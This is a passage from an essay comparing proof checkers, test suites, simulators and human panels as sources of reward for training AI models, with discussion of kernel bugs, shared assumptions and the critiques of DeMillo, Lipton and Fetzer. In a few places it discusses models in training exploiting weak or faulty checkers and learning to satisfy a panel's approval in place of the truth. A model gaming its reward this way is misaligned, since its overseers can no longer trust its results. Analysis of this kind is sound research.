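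Critics reply that this effect is too small and that some models outside the Qwen family also improve. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) compares clipped training on random rewards to methods that deliberately make a model's token choices less varied. These methods can also improve the model's reasoning without feedback on correctness.

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) emphasizes what the starting model can already do. If a prompt sometimes elicits useful behaviour, random rewards will sometimes reinforce it. In one experiment, the researchers trained an OLMo-2 model on strings of random tokens, either alone or with an instruction to solve a mathematics problem. The results differed sharply between the two versions, although neither contained a problem to solve.

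*Checking the Checkers* leaves the question open because the studies used different prompts, clipping rules and models. The explanations are also compatible, and each may be right about some models.

### How much of a gain belongs to the checker

When a model's score rises after training with a checker, the model may have learned something from the verdicts, or the training may have brought out what it already knew. The rise alone doesn't distinguish between these explanations, but a second run with random rewards can help. In the original experiment, random rewards produced about 74% of the gain. If the effects add, the correctness of the rewards accounts for only the remaining 7.7 points. If a model gains nothing from random rewards, then by the same subtraction, correctness accounts for the whole improvement.

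The main comparison by Yin and colleagues has no random-reward run, so it can't show how much of the gain on MATH500 came from the verdicts. MATH500 is also older than the model they trained. Their AIME results are better evidence of new skill because they include the 2026 competition, held after the model's release. Across three years of AIME problems, the checker-trained model rose from 7.7% to 14.3%, and the model trained on chat reached 11.7%. The difference between the two is small, but it is what one would expect if a checker helps most on problems the model can't already solve.

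Results from training with random rewards cast doubt on claims about what a model learned from its checker, but not on the checker's verdicts. If training with a checker mostly brings out abilities the model already had, its answers to unchecked questions depend heavily on what it learned before that training, from text written by people who made mistakes.

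## Whether moving the tie to the checker's assumptions is an improvement

To trust a supervisor's label for a sum, the trainer has to assume that the supervisor made no mistake on it. To trust a proof checker's verdict, the trainer has to assume that the kernel, the theory, the definitions and the machine are all free of faults. The case for using the checker is that people can do more to make sure these four assumptions hold, even though replacing one doubtful assumption with four seems worse.

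### What a checker's assumptions have in their favour

A kernel runs the same code on every proof, so anyone who examines it for one theorem has examined it for all of them. The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture led to a repair that also protects unrelated proofs. Confirming one of the supervisor's labels gives much less assurance about the next label.

People can also fix a checker's assumptions in advance. Kang and Kim require this for what they call assurance. Someone must choose the formal system before choosing the statement, because otherwise a person could always pick a system that derives whatever she wants. A supervisor's standards, by contrast, can shift once she sees an answer or hears who wrote it. But a standard set in advance can still be bad, as many of SWE-bench's tests were, and a fixed checker gives a model in training an unchanging target.

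Other people can rerun a checker to confirm its verdict. Dozens have compiled the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, but nobody would ask twelve referees to spend another four years on the Kepler conjecture. Outsiders can rerun the checker only if the proof is public. On 26 October OpenAI said its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, a framework behind much of particle physics, has a sound mathematical footing. According to the Hindustan Times article *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, the company is withholding the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it, so outsiders cannot check it.

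Finally, everyone who installs a repaired kernel can use it to recheck old proofs. A supervisor who learns about the third carry will label new sums correctly, but she has to redo the old ones by hand. Even after the kernel is repaired, a model that has already trained on faulty verdicts keeps whatever trick it learned until somebody retrains it.

### Fewer unproved claims, or different ones?

Kang and Kim make this case most carefully. A proof of safety replaces an unproved claim about one program with claims about the verifier, the theory, the definitions and the schema (the link between the model and the deployed system). They argue that proofs can share all of these except the schema.

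Suppose a company runs 500 programs and relies on one unproved safety claim for each. After verification, it relies on three shared claims and 500 schemas, so the number of claims has not fallen. If each program also needs its own definition of safety, the number roughly doubles.

The exchange can still be worthwhile if the new claims are easier to settle. An engineer can find out in an afternoon whether a network ever delivers a message twice, but she can't establish by testing that no sequence of messages will ever crash a server. Programs that run on the same type of processor can also share a description of its instructions, so the schemas overlap more than the count of 500 suggests. In security work, though, attackers will probe each schema.

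In pure mathematics there is no schema, and the number of claims does fall, because thousands of theorems depend on the same kernel and theory. Somebody still has to read each theorem's statement, but most of the definitions in it come from a widely used library.

### Proof as a social process

In 1979, when some computer scientists hoped to prove programs correct by machine, Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* that such proofs would not deserve the confidence people have in mathematics. Mathematicians do not usually believe a theorem because someone has derived it formally. The three wrote that nobody had formally derived almost any theorem, or ever would. Mathematicians believe a theorem after colleagues have read the proof, explained it to students, simplified it and used it in their own work, which tends to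 expose errors. A machine's verification of a program would never go through this process, because it would be long and dull and nobody would read or reuse it.

If that is right, scrutiny doesn't accumulate where it should. One reply is that readers of an ordinary proof both look for errors and learn from the argument, and a kernel takes over much of the search for errors. People then need to scrutinize the kernel and the statements, which are short and heavily used, but don't need to check the millions of lines between them.

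People also now work on formal proofs together and build on each other's work, which would have been hard to foresee in 1979. Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* describes a two-week workshop in June 2025 at which 57 early-career researchers worked on Lean proofs, including one of the prime number theorem. Software engineers had been filling in parts of that proof at weekends, guided by a map of the statements still to prove, and later users can build on the resulting lemmas. People at Anthropic drastically shortened the Riemann Hypothesis proof within days, the sort of simplification De Millo, Lipton and Perlis had in mind. Mathematicians have also begun to wait for Lean's verification. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) notes that Tristan Buckmaster held back a result because Lean had not yet verified it.

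The traditional process also has weaknesses. Kevin Buzzard writes in the Xena Project's *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled* that nine years earlier he realised he no longer trusted many human mathematicians on technical details. Bayer, Benzmüller and colleagues worry in *Mathematical Proof Between Generations* that proofs have become sophisticated enough to strain human comprehension, and that mathematicians define proof one way and practise it another.

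### *The Industrialization of Noise*

Two of the three returned to the subject after OpenAI released its October catalogue. In *The Industrialization of Noise*, DeMillo and Lipton (2026) argue that models can now produce proofs at almost no cost while human attention remains scarce, so good manuscripts will be lost among the many that go unread. They also repeat the earlier objections that people still have to check the definitions and the checker, and that nobody learns anything from a proof they can't read.

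Several of their factual claims are inaccurate. They say the catalogue claims full or partial solutions to 372 longstanding open problems, but according to Free Press Journal, these are 372 families of related results, and a family may include consequences or alternative proofs. They also say that Lean verified 162 of the papers, but that figure probably counts families. It would be 22% of the 722 manuscripts but 44% of the families, which is close to the 42% of main results that Infobae found in the repository.

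They also say that OpenAI "quietly" withdrew manuscripts, and they treat this as evidence that machine checking is fragile. But Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced the withdrawal of three manuscripts and explained each one. OpenAI had warned that its unformalized results might contain mistakes. The report doesn't say whether any of the three had a Lean proof, so we can't count the withdrawals as evidence against the kernel.

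In the Collatz case, DeMillo and Lipton wrongly blame the failure of nanoda, the independent kernel, on blind spots it shared with Lean's own kernel. The false disproof combined two unrelated bugs. The danger they describe does exist, since a mistake that both kernels shared, about what counts as a proposition, came to light some weeks later.

Their list of things a reader must trust is also too long. It includes the language model's chain of reasoning, which doesn't matter if the kernel is sound. They predict that provers will always report failure on truly interesting theorems, yet Lean has accepted complete proofs of Fermat's Last Theorem and the Riemann Hypothesis.

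DeMillo and Lipton have a better argument about definitions. In about 1750 Euler proposed that a solid with flat faces satisfies V − E + F = 2, where V, E and F count its vertices, edges and faces. This holds for a cube, where 8 − 12 + 6 = 2, but a picture frame gives 0, and a cube with a cubical hole sealed inside it gives 4. Mathematicians argued for a century about what should count as a polyhedron. DeMillo and Lipton think machine-written definitions hide more exceptions of this kind than anyone can examine.

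A proof assistant would have required Euler to write down a definition of a polyhedron. If that definition had included the picture frame, a sound kernel could not have accepted any proof of his formula, and the repeated failures might have led him to the frame. He would still have had to decide whether to exclude such solids or look for a broader formula that covers them, and most of the argument was about that choice.

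DeMillo and Lipton complain that a verified proof transmits a single bit, verified or not. This is a fair criticism of a mathematics made up only of such proofs. But a trainer who wants to know whether 5142 or 4142 is the right answer needs only one bit that is independent of the supervisor, and a proof nobody has read can provide it as well as a beautiful one can.

### Fetzer on physical machines

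The philosopher James Fetzer argued in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988) that no proof could guarantee a program's performance, even in theory. People can prove things about an algorithm because it is a logical structure, whereas a running program is a physical process. A proof can establish what the program will do if the machine behaves as the axioms describe, but only experience can show that the machine behaves that way.

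Kang and Kim make essentially the same point with their schema, and they are right. It applies to the checker too, because con-leche, the kernel with a proof of its own soundness, runs on an ordinary processor. But it is an objection to certainty, which neither a supervisor nor a checker gives a trainer. The supervisor's labels also reach the learner through physical machines, so in arithmetic or pure mathematics the checker adds little physical risk, and its users can rerun a proof on different hardware.

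Fetzer's point matters more in practice for deployed software. Testers who attacked verified systems found nearly all the faults outside the proved code, so the proofs had narrowed the search for faults but had not made the systems safe. Companies now want AI to verify software on a large scale. Metz notes in the New York Times that someone must first specify how each application should behave, and that even then the application may do something unexpected that lets an attacker in.

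### When a shared assumption fails

When a shared assumption is wrong, everything that depends on it fails at once. DeMillo and Lipton call this a "Single Point of Collapse", because later proofs may inherit a fault in a common library without anyone noticing.

A set of 1,000 lemmas could be checked in two ways. In the first, each lemma depends on its own assumption, which has a 1% chance of being false, independently of the others. In the second, all 1,000 lemmas depend on a single assumption with the same 1% chance of being false.

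| | Separate assumptions | One shared assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of unsupported lemmas | 10 | 10 |
| Chance that every lemma is supported | 0.004% | 99% |
| Chance that no lemma is supported | practically zero | 1% |

The expected damage is the same whether the lemmas share one assumption or rest on separate ones. Someone who uses the lemmas one at a time, and can tolerate a few bad ones, may prefer separate assumptions because they never all fail together. Someone proving a theorem that needs all 1,000 should much prefer the shared assumption, because with separate ones her theorem is almost certain to have a gap. Mathematics largely consists of theorems that depend on many others, and a proof the size of Fermat's Last Theorem would be almost certain to have a gap if each of its 29,511 theorems added a separate 1% risk.

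The shared 1% is also easier to reduce. People have one program to examine, where they would otherwise have 1,000 separate assumptions.

A kernel bug puts every earlier acceptance in doubt, but it rarely makes many of them wrong, because honest authors seldom write the inputs that trigger it. Users can also resolve the doubt quickly by rechecking all of Mathlib. A journal would have no comparable remedy if it found that one of its referees had been approving papers without proper review for twenty years.

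This depends on somebody finding the bug, because an undiscovered one does its damage unnoticed. In Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, declined to gloat over Lean's troubles because people have found soundness bugs in Isabelle and many other systems, and for all he knew another would turn up the next day.

Lean's developers responded by trying to limit the damage from bugs they haven't found. According to The Lean Language Reference, the kernel now checks the induction principles it generates. Two of that summer's exploits had worked by corrupting these principles. By default, the kernel also does not compute whole numbers larger than 128 megabytes. In July the developers had promised to invest in more independent checkers, and by mid-October they were shipping kernels with soundness proofs. This is good evidence that people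 can repair shared assumptions fast, but it doesn't show how many faults remain.

### Proof checkers, test suites and simulators compared

Most of the advantages so far belong to proof checkers. Test suites and simulators have them to a smaller degree.

| | Proof checker | Test suite | Simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many assumptions? | Few: the kernel, the theory, the definitions and the machine | Several for each test, including its expected output and the description it should match | Many: the equations, the numerical method, the measured inputs and the scoring rule |
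| How testable are they? | Bad proofs test the kernel, but no test can establish consistency | Planted faults and audits test the suite, if someone knows the right outputs | Real trials test everything together, slowly, and sometimes nobody can run them in time |
| How widely do verdicts share them? | All proofs share the kernel and the theory, and many share definitions | Tasks share the software that runs the tests, but seldom the tests | Many users share the physics code, but each target needs its own measurements |
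| How exposed are they to deliberate search? | Exploits are rare, but one may work for every theorem | Exploits are common, since a program need only satisfy the listed cases | Exploits are common, since search finds designs the developers never tried |

Because all theorems rely on the same kernel, an attacker who finds a kernel bug can prove anything with it, which makes such bugs more rewarding to look for. Sharing the kernel also makes defence easier, because one repair closes the hole for every theorem. In a test suite, an exploit for one task usually fails on the next, but each task also needs its own repair. When OpenAI's reviewers found a broken task in SWE-bench Pro, they learned little about the other 730 tasks.

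A simulator's assumptions are the hardest to repair in this way. Developers can fix a simulated floor that leaks energy for everyone who uses the physics code, but an engineer who corrects the simulated friction of one gripper has to start again with the next gripper.

The number of independent checkers is easy to overstate. A slide in Lean (2026) lists four kernels for Lean in three programming languages, but lean4lean is partly a port of the official kernel. Lean Kernel Arena's *sonanoda* describes another kernel, a modified copy of nanoda that skips one comparison to save time. It rejects all 49 bad proofs in its test set and accepts 100 of the 102 good ones, but it probably shares any mistakes that remain in the copied code.

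A trainer who plans to reward a model should probably give the most weight to the checker's exposure to search. A weak test suite can be adequate for a programmer checking her own honest work but become useless after a few rounds of training.

### When a panel of judges is better

Some questions have no specification worth checking. Alex Kontorovich, a mathematician at Rutgers, told the Simons Foundation that journals judge whether a paper is correct and whether it is interesting, and that Lean will certify that 17 plus 18 equals 35 without showing that the result is interesting. Infobae reports that Buzzard looked through thirty of OpenAI's manuscripts in his own field and thought seven were relevant. Whether a paper gives proper credit is another such question. Scientific American reports that experts found that two of the most exciting results OpenAI released in August used ideas from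 the recent literature without proper citation. A proof checker would accept those proofs with or without the citations.

A panel is also the better choice when nobody has formalized the argument. In February 2026 OpenAI ran a model on ten research problems that required full written proofs. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledges that such proofs are hard to verify without expert review.

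The case in between is a question whose specification is of doubtful quality. Suppose five judges each have an 80% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, and their errors are independent. Their majority is right 94% of the time. Now suppose a checker always applies its specification correctly, but there is a 30% chance that the specification doesn't capture the question, in which case the verdict is no better than a coin toss. The checker is then right 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 85% of the time, less often than the panel. It does better than the panel only if its specification has more than about an 88% chance of being right.

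The judges' independence matters as much as their skill. If all five make the same mistake on one question in ten, and are otherwise as before, their majority is right only 0.9 × 94% ≈ 85% of the time, which is no better than the checker. DeMillo and Lipton object for a similar reason to referees who are picked by a company and know what verdict it expects. They would rather an AI developer submitted an abstract to a meeting of the American Mathematical Society, which accepts all reasonable abstracts, and sent someone to defend the definitions before an audience that can ask anything.

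People can combine machine checking with human reading, and the Navier–Stokes proof shows why they should. OpenAI published a paper with a Lean proof in September. A team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge compared them and found that the Lean proof does not match the paper's argument, Hindustan Times reports. Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. The kernel's check supports the formal proof, but only human readers could discover that it doesn't support the written one.

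A panel also has a drawback for training, because a learner rewarded for the majority's approval can adopt a version of S in which the right answer is whatever five people would say. Trainers who must use a panel can at least choose judges with different backgrounds and check a sample of their verdicts on questions a calculator can answer.
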